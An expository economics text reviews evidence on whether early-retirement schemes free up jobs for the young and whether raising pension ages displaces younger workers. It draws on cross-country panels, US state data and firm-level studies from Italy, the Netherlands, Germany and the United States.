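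Belgium did not require employers that were restructuring or in economic difficulty to replace the workers they sent into prepension, and in such firms the minimum age for prepension could fall to 52 or even 50. Jousten and colleagues also list an exemption for employers that could not find a suitable replacement.

That last exemption reflects a practical difficulty. A skilled worker of 60 and an unemployed school-leaver are seldom interchangeable, so an employer may have to choose between leaving the work undone and hiring someone who cannot yet do it. CREDOC (1997), a French research centre, studied firms that let older staff go half-time and hired people to make up the hours. These firms had trouble finding people, but they recruited on schedule, often for the same posts, and their headcounts stayed stable. Since the rule required them to hire, we can't infer from this how many would have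 done so without it.

West Germany's 1984 Vorruhestand ("pre-retirement") law left the terms to unions and employers, and the state subsidised the payments to early retirees only where the firm refilled the job. DIW's *Mögliche Beschäftigungseffekte der Vorruhestandsregelung* (1984), by a Berlin economic research institute, reported that many unions, including those in important industries, were not interested. They preferred a shorter working week, which they expected to reduce unemployment much more. Kühlewind (1986) found that agreements covered just over a third of the older workers concerned, and that just under 45,000 people were drawing the payment at the end of 1985. Kühlewind put the refill rate at 60 to 70%, which implies that employers refilled between 27,000 and 31,500 of those jobs and left the rest unfilled despite the subsidy.

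Altersteilzeit ("part-time work for older employees"), which Germany introduced in the 1990s, did worse on this measure. It was meant to let people ease into retirement by halving their hours, but by the end of 2009 about 90% of participants were working full-time for the first half of the period and not at all for the second. The employment agency paid only for refilled jobs, and most firms did without the money, so it was subsidising only about a third of participants. Unemployed people had filled 38% of the subsidised jobs. Apprentices and newly trained workers had filled the other 62%, and German firms take on many of those every year anyway. This means unemployed people are known to have replaced only about one participant in eight. The true share may be higher, since some firms may have refilled jobs without claiming the subsidy.

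Dutch unions and employers set up early-retirement schemes, known as VUT, industry by industry from the mid-1970s. Current workers' contributions paid for benefits of around 80% of former pay. Politicians and unions justified the schemes partly as a way to make room for the young, but the schemes usually let each firm decide whether to replace the workers who left.

### Why the schemes were hard to close

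Early exit suited both employers and workers. Employers could shed expensive workers without a dispute, the workers received a secure income, and taxpayers and contributors, who had no part in the negotiations, paid most of the cost. In France, payments for early exit rose from 19% of public spending on employment measures in 1973 to 40% by 1982.

The solidarity contracts cost so much because they were popular. About 200,000 people, or 15% of the age group, joined within 18 months (Aucouturier, 1994, *Les allocataires des régimes de préretraite-État*). The government stopped taking entrants at the end of 1983 but had to keep paying those already in. Two years later 106,000 people were still drawing the benefit, and the last of them left only at the end of the decade. Britain's spending also lagged, though for less time, peaking in 1984–85, when the number of new entrants had already fallen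 by two thirds.

France also replaced one early route out of work with a wider one. It had been paying large numbers of people aged 60 to 64 through unemployment insurance, and in 1983 it gave most of them a full pension from 60 instead. Ben Salem and colleagues explain that the pension system was in surplus, because the small generation born during the First World War was reaching retirement, while the unemployment fund was in deficit. The lower pension age outlasted this temporary surplus. The government expected pre-retirement to dwindle after the 1983 change, but it grew among people aged 55 to 59.

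When governments tightened these schemes, older workers left by routes that did not require employers to replace them. From 1985 France excused older unemployed people from looking for work, and in the 1990s they came to outnumber those in the official pre-retirement schemes. West German firms could dismiss workers at 59, and the workers then lived on unemployment benefit until they qualified for a pension at 60. In Belgium, employers avoided the stricter prepension rules by paying workers a lump sum to become unemployed. Belgians called these arrangements "Canada Dry", after a ginger ale advertised as looking like beer. In 1996 the government made them easier by excusing people from job search from age 50, after a year without work.

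In Britain, older workers also left through disability benefit. The number of people over 50 on Invalidity Benefit rose steeply as the Job Release Scheme wound down, and Banks and colleagues describe the benefit as a major path out of work from the mid-1980s. Few of these people can have been workers who would otherwise have applied for Job Release, since that scheme took people only in the last years before pension age and had just 12,000 entrants a year by 1986–87. The decline of heavy industry probably mattered more. Disability benefit also had none of the features that were supposed to help the young, since it did not require employers to hire anyone and could last for fifteen years instead of one. In 1995 the government introduced a stricter health test, which stopped the growth in claims but did not reverse it.

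## Twelve countries compared

Britain's Job Release Scheme was too small to visibly affect national youth employment, but other countries moved many more older people out of work. In 2010 the economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise published a comparison of Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States.

Using the same template, a team in each country wrote a history of pension reforms, looking for signs that youth unemployment had prompted them. Each team then estimated how employment among people aged 55 to 64 moved with employment and unemployment among those aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 54. The German data run from 1960 to 2006, while the Belgian data cover only 1983 to 2004. In the summary chapter, Gruber and colleagues call the idea being tested the "boxed economy", in which each additional older worker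 displaces a younger one.

### Women's entry into work

Their first test compares women and men instead of old and young. Between 1960 and 2007, the number of women in the American labour force grew by almost 48 million. If the number of jobs were fixed, men should have lost work wherever women gained it. From 1983 to 2003, women's employment rate rose by an average of 23 percentage points in the six countries where it rose most, and men's fell by 2. In the other six, women's rate rose by only 6 points and men's fell by 4.

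If women had displaced men one for one, men's employment in the first group would have fallen by about 23 points, so the number of jobs was clearly not fixed over twenty years. Over the longest period available for each country, men's employment fell by 4 points in both groups, so the comparison doesn't show that women's entry helped men. Women also entered work gradually, and strong demand for labour may have drawn them in, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens within three or four years of a sudden wave of retirements.

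### The tax force to retire

Gruber and Wise had earlier measured how strongly each country's pension rules discourage older people from working. Someone who works another year at 60 gives up a year of pension, and unless later payments rise enough to compensate, their expected lifetime pension shrinks. If the wage is €30,000 and the loss is €12,000, the rules act like a 40% tax on that year's wage. The "tax force to retire" is the sum of these rates for every year from the earliest pension age to 69. A steady 40% from 60 to 69 would give a tax force of 4. In some countries, the loss for a single year exceeded 80% of the wage.

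Across eleven of the countries, the tax force accounted for 81% of the variation in the share of men aged 55 to 65 who were outside the labour force. In 1995, youth unemployment was slightly higher, and youth employment slightly lower, in countries where the tax force was high. If the older men's departure had opened jobs for the young, youth unemployment should have been lower in those countries.

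Gruber and colleagues suggest that, if anything, paying older people to leave reduces youth employment. *Social Security, Retirement, and Youth Employment*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which ran the project, repeated the suggestion. The data are too limited to support it. With only eleven countries, the tax force would have to account for about 36% of the variation to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance. It accounted for 23% of the variation in youth unemployment and 10% of the variation in youth employment.

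### Before and after the reforms

A sudden change in pension rules is a better test if the government didn't make it because of youth unemployment. From 1972, Germany let men retire at 63 and women at 60 without reducing their pensions for the earlier start. Denmark introduced the Post Employment Wage, an early-retirement benefit, in 1979. France made early retirement easier in steps from 1971 and lowered the normal pension age to 60 in 1983.

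The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last two columns give rough estimates of how much youth employment would have risen, other things equal, if young people without jobs had taken all of the vacated jobs or one in five of them, the share in the earlier worked example. The estimates assume the same number of people at every age, so there are twice as many people aged 55 to 64, and half as many men aged 61 to 65, as there are people aged 20 to 24.

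| Case | Older employment | Youth employment | Youth unemployment | If the young took every job | If they took one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1972–76, ages 55–64 | −7 | −2 | +1.7 | +14 | +3 |
| Denmark, 1978–83, men 61–65 | −23 | −5 | +4 | +12 | +2 |
| France, 1971–93, ages 55–64 | −21 | Fell about as much | Rose | +42 | +8 |

Gruber and colleagues call such cases natural experiments and say that they avoid the confounding effect of economic shocks. That is hard to accept, because the German period includes the oil crisis of 1973, and the Danish period includes the second oil shock and the recession that followed. If young Germans had taken every vacated job, the downturn would have had to reduce their employment by 16 percentage points in four years, which is not believable. If they had taken one in five, the reduction from the downturn would have had to be about 5 points,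 which is quite possible. The equivalent figures for Denmark are about 17 and 7.

The Danish government's motives are also in doubt. Gruber and colleagues think it unlikely that youth unemployment prompted the reform, because it had barely changed since 1975. But they quote the labour minister, Svend Auken, speaking about the new benefit in 1978: "Unemployment among the youth is perhaps the most serious problem of today". A persistently high rate could have worried him as much as a rising one.

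Reforms that kept older people in work avoid this problem, because governments don't raise the retirement age to help the young find jobs. Germany began phasing in pension cuts for early retirees in 1998. Between 1997 and 2006, employment among 55- to 64-year-olds rose from 40% to 49%, youth employment did not change, and youth unemployment fell slightly. In France, employment rose among both older and young people between 1993 and 2005, after the government tightened pension rules.

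Employment among older people eventually turned upward in all twelve countries. From the start of each upturn, it rose by an average of 8.1 points, while youth employment rose by 4.7 points and youth unemployment fell by 2.6, after adjusting for economic growth. However, the size of the rise among older people explained only 3% of the differences between countries in youth employment, so the young neither visibly lost nor gained where older employment rose most. A general recovery could explain why both groups did better.

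### France against Britain

Comparing two similar countries removes some of the effects of shocks that hit both. Until 1983, employment among men aged 60 to 64 fell by similar amounts in France and Britain, and youth unemployment rose almost identically. France then made its lower pension age permanent, while Britain wound down its Job Release scheme.

By 2000, only 14% of Frenchmen in this age group had jobs, compared with about half of British men. The gap had grown from 15 points in 1968 to more than 35. Yet Banks and colleagues found that the unemployed share of 20- to 24-year-olds stayed very similar in the two countries, and in later years was if anything higher in France.

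On the same rough assumptions as before, an extra 20 points of men aged 60 to 64 equals 10 points of all 20- to 24-year-olds. If unemployed young people had taken all of the older men's jobs, the unemployed share of that age group should have been about 10 points lower in France than in Britain, which would have been obvious. If they had taken one in five, it should have been about 2 points lower, a gap that other differences between the countries could easily hide, such as how many young people were still studying.

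### The panel estimates

Gruber and colleagues also pooled all the countries and years in what economists call a panel. The equation is

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Eᵢₜ + β₂Xᵢₜ + cᵢ + yₜ + uᵢₜ

Y is the youth employment rate in country i and year t, and E is the employment rate of people aged 55 to 64. The controls, X, are GDP per head, its growth, and manufacturing's share of the economy. The country effect, c, removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect, y, removes changes that affect all countries equally in a given year. The remaining variation, u, is unexplained.

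A value of 0.91 for β₁, the coefficient of interest, means that youth employment is on average 0.91 percentage points higher when older employment is one point higher, with the other variables in the equation held constant. In a country with two million people aged 55 to 64 and one million aged 20 to 24, 20,000 more older workers would go with 9,100 more young workers.

The table shows β₁ for each outcome. The "levels" estimates compare rates in the same year, and the lagged ones compare youth employment with older people's employment three years earlier. The last specification uses percentage changes, so its coefficients are in percent instead of percentage points.

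| Specification | Youth employment | Youth unemployment | Youth in school | Employment, 25–54 | Unemployment, 25–54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without controls** | | | | | |
| Levels | 0.66 | −0.37 | −0.45 | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| Three-year lag | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.39 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Five-year change | 0.84 | −0.44 | −0.29 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Five-year percentage change | 0.61 | −1.87 | −0.72 | 0.24 | −2.19 |
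| **With controls** | | | | | |
| Levels | 0.91 | −0.23 | −0.91 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Three-year lag | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.80 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Five-year change | 0.57 | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Five-year percentage change | 0.49 | −0.91 | −0.62 | 0.14 | −0.96 |

Every employment coefficient is positive. Only the 0.11 for youth unemployment three years later suggests displacement, and it is borderline statistically significant. Youth employment rises by 0.54 in the same specification, so the 0.11 isn't evidence of fewer jobs. Fewer young people are in school, so more of them are looking for work, and some have not found it.

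The schooling column may be misleading for a different reason. Gruber and colleagues think good job prospects draw young people out of education. But in many countries studying became more common in the same decades that early retirement spread, so youth employment and older employment fell together for unrelated reasons. The year effects remove this trend only to the extent that all twelve countries share it.

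### Do the controls remove the booms?

Year effects also don't account for a boom in just one country, which pushes β₁ up even if older workers are taking some jobs from the young. The controls are supposed to adjust for such booms, but GDP is an imperfect measure of how eager employers are to hire.

In the comparisons of upturns, Gruber and colleagues used a different correction. They estimated how each country's employment rates normally moved with the same economic measures, then subtracted the predicted movement. For France, Germany and Japan, this produced youth unemployment rates below zero in some years. Such rates are impossible, so the method was probably removing too much, or the wrong thing.

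GDP can also be too strong a control. When more older people work, their extra output and spending are the main reason to expect more jobs for others, and holding GDP constant removes this effect from the estimate. The 0.91 also looks suspicious, because with output per head held constant, more older workers should mean less work for everyone else. Such a large positive coefficient probably still includes some of the effect of economic booms.

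Youth unemployment could also influence pension policy, as it did with Job Release. Employment rates for the old and the young can then fall together even if the policy helped a few young people. Dutch policy also responded to youth unemployment. Kapteyn, de Vos and Kalwij (2010), in *Early Retirement and Employment of the Young in the Netherlands*, describe "Young for Old", a 1975 proposal by a union official, Toon Riemen. An official commission thought it wouldn't reduce youth unemployment, but the minister tried it anyway in education and construction.

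Their statistical test supports this account. Past changes in youth employment helped predict changes in Dutch retirement incentives. The test estimated many coefficients from only about thirty years of data, so the history is the better evidence.

Economists would normally respond by isolating the retirements caused by pension rules alone and checking whether youth employment changed after them. Gruber and colleagues tried to build a yearly index of retirement incentives to do this, but could not get it to work consistently across countries. In Britain, the incentives predicted which individuals would retire but not how many people would retire each year.

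Gruber and colleagues rely instead on the agreement between their methods. The natural experiments, the comparisons of upturns and the panel all fail to show displacement, and the researchers think it unlikely that the same flaw affects them all. This is a fair argument against reverse causation, since reverse causation doesn't apply to the reforms of the 1990s. It is less convincing on booms and recessions, which could have affected all of the comparisons.

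### How large an effect the data can rule out

In the earlier example of a country with two million older people and one million young ones, 20,000 more older workers would raise the older employment rate by one percentage point. If they displaced 20,000 young workers, the youth employment rate would fall by two points, and β₁ would be −2. If they displaced 4,000, β₁ would be −0.4.

With controls, the levels and lagged estimates are 0.91 and 0.54. If the true effect were −2, booms that the controls missed and other distortions would have to have raised the estimates by 2.5 to 2.9. If it were −0.4, they would have to have raised them by only 0.9 to 1.3. In the British data, adding the three controls cut the levels coefficient from 1.10 to 0.37 and the lagged one from 1.01 to 0.09, so removing part of the boom lowered the estimates by 0.7 to 0.9. A further distortion of about that size is plausible,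 so the true effect could be −0.4, but an effect of −2 would require a distortion about three times as large, which is hard to believe.

The standard errors on the youth employment estimates, 0.09 to 0.10, understate the uncertainty because they measure random variation, not the bias from a boom that consistently pushes estimates upward.

Displacement is harder to rule out if the job losses are spread across all ages. One lost job for each older worker would then lower employment among people aged 20 to 54 by only about 0.3 points. The panel estimates are still positive, but the gap between them and the predicted loss is smaller, so the argument depends more on the long-run evidence from women's entry into work and from growing labour forces.

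The Dutch results show how a single country can mislead. With controls, Kapteyn and colleagues found no clear link between older and youth employment. For 25- to 54-year-olds, the coefficient on older employment was about −0.3, nearly what full displacement of that age group would produce, but the negative link disappeared once they allowed for a steady trend. The most likely explanation is that Dutch women were entering work while older men were leaving it.

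### American states and a larger panel

American states share a central bank and a public pension system, which removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Munnell and Wu (2012), in *Are aging Baby Boomers squeezing young workers out of jobs?*, used state data for 1977 to 2011. They wanted to cover hours and pay as well as jobs, and to include the recession after 2007, which came too late for the twelve-country study.

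When the employment rate of 55- to 64-year-olds was one percentage point higher, youth employment was 0.21 points higher and youth unemployment was 0.11 points lower. When Munnell and Wu controlled for permanent differences between states, the estimates shrank and only the employment figure remained statistically significant. They found no sign of crowding out in wages or in separate estimates for people with more and less education.

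The overall result was the same during the recession, when a shortage of jobs should matter most. Among women, however, higher employment at older ages during the recession went with more unemployment among the young and lower pay among those aged 25 to 54. Testing this many groups and outcomes can be expected to produce an occasional result by chance, so this is only a hint.

Munnell and Wu also tried to account for shared booms by using death rates among older men. These rates reflect the men's health, which affects how many older people work, and presumably have little direct effect on young people's jobs. They looked only at the differences in older employment that death rates could predict, and found no significant effect on the young. They took this as further confirmation and wrote of the question, "This horse has been beaten to death." But an estimate that can't be distinguished from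 zero may also be compatible with modest crowding out. Places with high death rates may also have weak economies, which would affect young people directly.

In *Retirement of Older Workers and Employment of the Young*, Kalwij, Kapteyn and de Vos (2010) extended the international evidence to 22 rich countries from 1960 to 2008. They used a dynamic model, which accounts for how heavily each year's employment depends on the previous year's. They found no sign that young and old workers were substitutes, and only "some minor complementarities". This result is more believable than the large positive coefficients in the twelve-country panel.

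The 2019 update of the IZA World of Labor review concludes that there is no overall trade-off between jobs for older and younger workers. It relies heavily on the German, Danish and French cases, which it presents as evidence of cause and effect despite the recessions. The review also lists Hungary, Ireland, Norway and Spain as countries where older employment rose while youth employment fell, especially during the financial crisis. It adds newer research from Italy and Norway in which individual firms that kept more older workers hired fewer young ones.

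## What firms do when older workers stay longer

A sudden rise in the pension age affects some firms much more than others, because only firms with staff close to retirement have to keep people they expected to lose. Researchers can compare these firms with others in the same country and year, which removes much of the effect of a boom or slump. This makes the test cleaner than one based on national employment rates, which rise and fall with the economy at every age. The studies count locked-in workers, who are older workers who would have retired but must keep working because the pension age rose.

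Most governments announce a higher pension age years ahead and phase it in, which gives employers time to adjust, but Italy gave them a month. In late November 2011 the interest rate on its long-term bonds reached a record 7.56%. On 4 December its new government approved a pension reform that took effect in January. Some workers had to wait up to six years longer for a pension. Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2021), in *In medio stat victus*, describe a man born in 1950 who planned to retire in December 2012 and had to wait until September 2017.

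The length of the wait depended on a worker's sex, age and years of contributions, so two colleagues of nearly the same age could face very different delays. Almost 90% of workers in these generations retired within a year of qualifying for a pension. Employers could therefore plan for their departure, and the reform disrupted those plans.

The test is clean, but Italy in 2012 was unusual. It was in a deep recession and, as a euro member, could not cut its own interest rates. National agreements set most pay. Firms with more than 15 staff could be made to rehire anyone they had dismissed unfairly, and courts were especially protective of older workers. In the earlier model of the firm, older workers displace younger ones only if pay is slow to adjust and the employer can't easily shed older staff. Both conditions held in Italy, so any displacement there may be larger than in other countries.

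### One reform, four estimates

In 2016 Boeri and colleagues estimated that firms hired roughly one fewer young person full-time for every five older workers who had to delay retirement by a year. They attributed to the pension reform 36,000 of the 150,000 youth jobs that Italy had lost.

The figure for the young held up in the version they published five years later, which covers about 79,000 private firms with more than 15 staff. For each locked-in worker, a firm lost 0.2 workers under 30 and 0.7 workers aged between 30 and 55. Boeri and colleagues suggest that firms lost more middle-aged workers because they are closer substitutes for older ones, most firms have more of them to begin with, and a firm short of cash saves more by cutting someone on higher pay.

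They also found that the affected firms had been shrinking before the reform. An Italian firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring, because dismissing workers is difficult. Its staff then grow older, and more of them are close to retirement when the pension age rises. To correct for this, Boeri and colleagues predicted each firm's share of older workers from death rates in its region and industry, but the estimates barely changed.

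Two of their results suggest that the earlier decline is still distorting the figures. First, the number of older workers in a firm rose by only 0.2 for each locked-in worker. Taken literally, this means firms gave up 0.9 of a younger worker to keep 0.2 of an older one. Second, the total loss over three years reached 2.1 jobs per locked-in worker. A struggling firm might cut two jobs because it has to keep one person, but it is more likely that many of these firms would have kept shrinking anyway, as Boeri and colleagues partly accept. Their estimates are probably too high, especially for the middle-aged.

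Bovini and Paradisi (2019), in *Labor substitutability and the impact of raising the retirement age*, dealt with this problem more convincingly. They studied firms with 3 to 200 employees, looked only at staff who had expected to qualify for a pension by 2014, and compared firms by the average delay these workers faced rather than by their number of older workers. Whether a firm's 60-year-olds have 36 or 39 years of contributions is largely a matter of chance. Before the reform, firms whose workers would later face long delays had hired and dismissed people in much the same way as other firms.

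For each older worker who stayed at least a year longer, firms laid off 0.16 more permanent employees and hired 0.29 fewer people, on average over the four years after the reform. That was a 37% rise in layoffs and a 5.5% fall in hiring. The layoffs affected other older workers more than the young, while the fall in hiring was mostly in temporary jobs for young and middle-aged people. Both changes mainly affected people in the same broad type of work (manual, white-collar or managerial) as the worker who stayed.

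The fall in hiring is less certain than the rise in layoffs. A larger team that included Bovini and Paradisi later reworked the study. *Longer Careers* (Ferrari, Kabátek and Morris, 2023) reports that the new version found 10% more layoffs for a typical difference in delay, but only a 1% fall in hiring, which could be due to chance.

Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter (2021), in *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes*, found the opposite in a study of 1,025 firms with at least 50 employees. A 10% rise in the number of older workers led to 1.8% more workers under 35 and 1.3% more aged 35 to 54. Each additional older worker led firms to employ roughly 0.5 more young workers and 0.8 more middle-aged ones. Output and labour costs grew in line with the workforce, so output per worker did not fall. Carta and colleagues conclude that experienced workers have skills that employers struggle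 to find elsewhere, and that firms able to keep those workers can expand.

Their estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no extra younger workers to about one. The central figure of 1.3 extra younger workers for each older one is also higher than any in the earlier table on substitution, where the most favourable was about one for one. The study is good evidence that these firms did not cut many younger workers, but weaker evidence that they hired many more.

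Studies of firms can't tell whether a young person whom one employer turns away finds work with another. Bertoni and Brunello (2020), in *Does a Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?*, therefore compared 102 Italian provinces between 2008 and 2015. For every 1,000 locked-in workers in a province, they found 833 more people aged 55 to 70 in work, 273 fewer aged 16 to 29 and 199 fewer aged 30 to 54. The net result was

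833 − 273 − 199 = 361

more people in work. With a fixed number of jobs, the total would not have changed. With no displacement at all, it would have risen by 833. The actual figure lies between the two, with 0.57 of a younger person losing work for each additional older person in work.

Employment fell proportionally most among the young, by 0.86% per 1,000 locked-in workers, against 0.12% for people aged 30 to 54. The average province had almost 6,800 locked-in workers, which implies that the reform cut youth employment by 5.8%. Youth employment fell by 13.7% between 2011 and 2015, so on this estimate the reform accounts for about two fifths of the fall. In 2016, Boeri and colleagues estimated the share at about a quarter.

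The evidence for losses among the young is stronger than the evidence for a net gain. When Bertoni and Brunello removed province-specific trends from their model, the estimated effect on total employment turned negative, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from the original estimate.

| Study | Compared | Measured per | Young workers | Middle-aged workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeri and colleagues | Firms with more than 15 staff | Locked-in worker | −0.20 | −0.70 |
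| Bovini and Paradisi | Firms with 3 to 200 staff | Worker who stayed | 0.29 fewer hires and 0.16 more layoffs at all ages | |
| Carta and colleagues | Firms with 50 or more staff | Additional older worker | +0.52 | +0.79 |
| Bertoni and Brunello | Provinces | Locked-in worker | −0.27 | −0.20 |

### Why the estimates differ

Firm size explains part of the disagreement. When Carta and colleagues split their sample in half by firm size, they found gains only in firms with more than about 170 employees, a group that Bovini and Paradisi mostly left out. A large firm can find other work for someone it did not expect to keep, but a workshop with twelve staff may have only one job of the kind that person does.

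Carta and colleagues also made a simpler comparison across 1.5 million firms of all sizes and again found that older and younger employment rose together. This result doesn't settle much because they had no contribution records for these firms and could not tell which workers were locked in. The pattern may only mean that growing firms keep and hire people of every age.

Small firms are also more likely to have trouble borrowing. In the study by Boeri and colleagues, a typical affected firm paid about €100,000 in unplanned wages to its locked-in workers over the whole delay. In 2012 many Italian firms could not borrow to cover such a bill, so they had to spend less on other staff. Carta and colleagues cite Dutch research in which the losses for young workers occurred mainly in firms short of cash.

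Carta and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how Boeri and colleagues measured the reform. An early version of the Boeri paper used the share of a firm's older workers who had to stay. A firm where one of two older workers had to stay therefore scored the same whether it employed 20 people or 200, although the smaller firm would be affected much more. The criticism is fair, but the published version uses the number of workers who had to stay and still shows losses.

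Displacement doesn't seem to happen only in recessions, when firms have too little work to need extra staff. Bertoni and Brunello also studied the pension reforms of 1995 and 1997, when the Italian economy was growing slowly. For every 1,000 workers those reforms locked in, regions lost 121 youth jobs. The same method gave 168 for the 2011 reform, and the difference could easily be chance. The evidence isn't decisive, because the earlier reforms mostly affected public employees in their forties and early fifties, and the comparison covers only 19 regions.

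The estimates also depend on how long after the reform researchers measure the effects. In the firms that Bovini and Paradisi studied, the effects faded as the older workers finally left, as we would expect if the reform had only delayed their replacement. But across provinces, Bertoni and Brunello found larger employment losses when they extended their data to 2018. Their percentages imply that every 1,000 locked-in workers were associated with roughly 500 fewer young people in work, 430 fewer in the middle age group and 670 more older people, so total employment fell.

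If the usual long-run argument is right, the losses should have shrunk as the economy adjusted. The provincial figures don't fit that argument well, but older workers simply taking younger people's jobs doesn't fully explain them either, because the provinces lost more jobs for younger people than they gained for older ones. Italy also changed its dismissal rules and subsidised new hires in 2015, which may have helped some provinces more than others.

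Comparing provinces also misses any benefit that reaches the whole country, such as cheaper government borrowing or lower taxes than would otherwise have been needed, because it helps every province. Studying a longer period would not fix this. The national loss in youth employment can therefore be smaller than the loss in provinces with many locked-in workers relative to the others.

Other local employers did not make up for the lost youth jobs, at least during the slump. Per locked-in worker, provinces lost slightly more youth jobs than the affected firms did. Lower spending may be one reason, because household consumption fell in the regions with more locked-in workers. Firms also closed more often in those regions, but the ones that closed were tiny and employed few people.

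### Blocked promotions

A reform can leave the number of jobs unchanged and still hold back younger workers. Bovini and Paradisi followed people who were already working beside the locked-in workers in 2011. Where the average delay was 1.37 years longer, co-workers' combined earnings were €11,395 (1.8%) lower. About half of the loss came from people losing their jobs and the rest from slower pay growth among those who stayed. Pay inside the firm accounted for 70% of the loss for middle-aged workers and 40% for young workers, whose losses came more from being out of work.

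The later study by the larger team looked at promotion in more detail. It found that older workers who stayed on in senior posts slowed their colleagues' promotions and pay growth, but only in firms with little room to expand (reported in Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026, *The Age Divide in the American Workplace*). When a firm isn't growing enough to create another senior post, someone usually has to leave before a colleague can move up.

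Italy's recession and the suddenness of its reform might have produced these results. The Netherlands is a useful check, because its government gave several years' notice and the economy was doing well. Between 2015 and 2019 the Dutch pension age rose in steps of three or four months, from 65 years and 3 months to 66 years and 4 months. Dutch employees need a new contract to work past that age, and most stop. Ferrari and colleagues compared firms with 5 to 200 staff whose older employees were born just before or just after the cutoff dates for a later pension age.

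The table shows what happened over 21 months for each full-time worker whose retirement the reform delayed.

| Length of delay | Change in hires | Change in promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 months | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| 13 months | −0.55 | −1.34 |

The promotion figures are statistically significant, and the hiring figures narrowly miss the usual threshold. Ferrari and colleagues counted any lasting 10% rise in monthly earnings as a promotion. Many Dutch employees work part-time, so someone could earn a "promotion" by moving from three days a week to four. For short delays in retirement, most of the missed promotions were missed increases in hours. Slower growth in hourly pay mattered more when the delay was long.

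Reduced hiring and shorter hours for co-workers together offset between 66% and 90% of the extra hours that older people worked. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a full offset. The amount of work within a small or medium-sized Dutch firm does look almost fixed over less than two years.

When a retirement was late, most of the people who missed out on a job in the Netherlands would have come from another employer. They kept the job they had but missed out on a better one. Two thirds of the additional people firms hired around a normal retirement raised their earnings by at least 10%. Some people without work also missed a chance to get it, but they were fewer, so the Netherlands did not necessarily lose nearly as much work as it gained.

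Ferrari and colleagues estimate that when one person delayed retirement by six months, total earnings in the firm rose by about €21,000 for workers over 50 and fell by about €6,000 for those aged 20 to 34. Men's total earnings rose by about €15,000, and women's fell by about €2,000. Older workers with well-paid full-time jobs are more often men, while the people who would have got extra hours or a new job are more often women.

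Germany gave even longer notice. In 1999 it abolished retirement at 60 for women born in 1952 or later, the oldest of whom were then 47. This raised their earliest pension age by at least three years. Badalyan compared workplaces that employed the same number of women born between 1950 and 1953 but differed in how many were born after the cut-off. For example, two otherwise similar firms might each employ one woman in this age group, one born in December 1951 and the other in January 1952.

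The firms did almost nothing to prepare. But once the women reached 60, the firms made 0.63 fewer outside hires and gave younger colleagues 0.46 fewer promotions for each woman who stayed because of the reform. These two figures should not be added, because one retirement can lead to both a promotion and a hire.

Middle-aged women, who were often next in line for the older women's jobs, lost the most promotions. The losses occurred among people in the same occupation and were larger where many colleagues competed for the same few posts. Badalyan found no general loss in other occupations within the firm, and pay rose slightly where the older women had specialised knowledge. An experienced buyer who stays on may hold up a junior buyer's career while making the production staff more productive.

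Hiring fell most where suitable recruits were scarce. Badalyan attributes this to the cost of replacing workers. A firm that would have had to search for months for a replacement saves a lot when its experienced worker stays, so it has more reason to put off hiring.

German and Dutch employers had years to prepare and still hired fewer people, so it is hard to blame displacement inside firms on Italy's credit squeeze or on surprise alone. Unlike Italian firms, Dutch firms did not increase layoffs. An employer with time and money can adjust by not advertising jobs, which hurts people outside the firm and employees hoping for promotion but doesn't put current employees out of work.

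### Worse jobs in America

The United States has had no comparable overnight reform, but Americans have been retiring later since the mid-1990s, and people over 55 have increasingly held professional and managerial jobs. Mohnen (2025), in *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the US Youth Labor Market*, compared local labour markets between 1980 and 2017. A place where many residents are 62 will soon have more retirements than one where most older residents are 50. These differences depend largely on how many people were born in each place decades ago, so the current local economy is unlikely to have caused them.

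Where fewer people retired, Mohnen found no significant effect on how many young people had jobs, but fewer of them worked in high-skill jobs and more in low-skill ones. Young people's wages also fell, and they changed jobs less often. This may help explain why Munnell and Wu, who looked mainly at employment and pay across whole states, found so little. Part of the damage is in the kind of work young people do, which employment figures don't measure because a graduate who works in a shop still counts as employed.

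Mohnen explains that later retirement has mostly added to the number of people in high-skill work, where younger and older workers compete with each other more closely than high-skill workers compete with low-skill workers. This lowers young people's pay in high-skill jobs relative to low-skill jobs, so those who were only just suited to high-skill jobs take other work.

An earlier draft, Mohnen's *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the U.S. Youth Labor Market* (2019), gives the size of the effects, though the published figures may differ. When the employment rate of people over 55 rose by one percentage point over ten years, the share of young workers in high-skill jobs fell by 0.6 points, their wages fell by 3.3%, and more of them stayed in education or moved away. Mohnen calculated that later retirement explained 30% of the rise in the share of young workers in low-skill jobs since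 1980.

Mohnen's wage estimate can't apply to the whole country. The national employment rate of people over 55 rose from about 30% in the mid-1990s to about 40%, which by that estimate would have cut young people's wages by roughly a third. But in Bianchi and Paradisi's data, the real weekly pay of full-time workers under 30 was 17% below its 1976 level in 1995 and 5% above it in 2024. Other changes may have raised young people's pay, but hardly by enough to offset a loss of a third. Mohnen's results are better evidence that places with fewer retirements offered young people worse jobs than other places did.

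Bianchi and Paradisi use national data to show how far older workers have pulled ahead. Their figures cover full-time employees in private firms.

| | Mid-1970s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How much more workers over 50 earned than those under 30 | About 35% | 47% |
| How much likelier workers over 50 were to hold a well-paid management job | 5 points | 8.3 points |
| Well-paid management jobs as a share of all jobs | Just over 5% | Just over 7% |

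The share of management jobs grew, so a loss of these jobs does not explain why young people fell behind. Bianchi and Paradisi argue that older workers are staying in them longer, which delays promotions for the people below. They add that a later promotion does not fully make up for the delay, because people can't easily borrow against future pay to buy a home or start a family.

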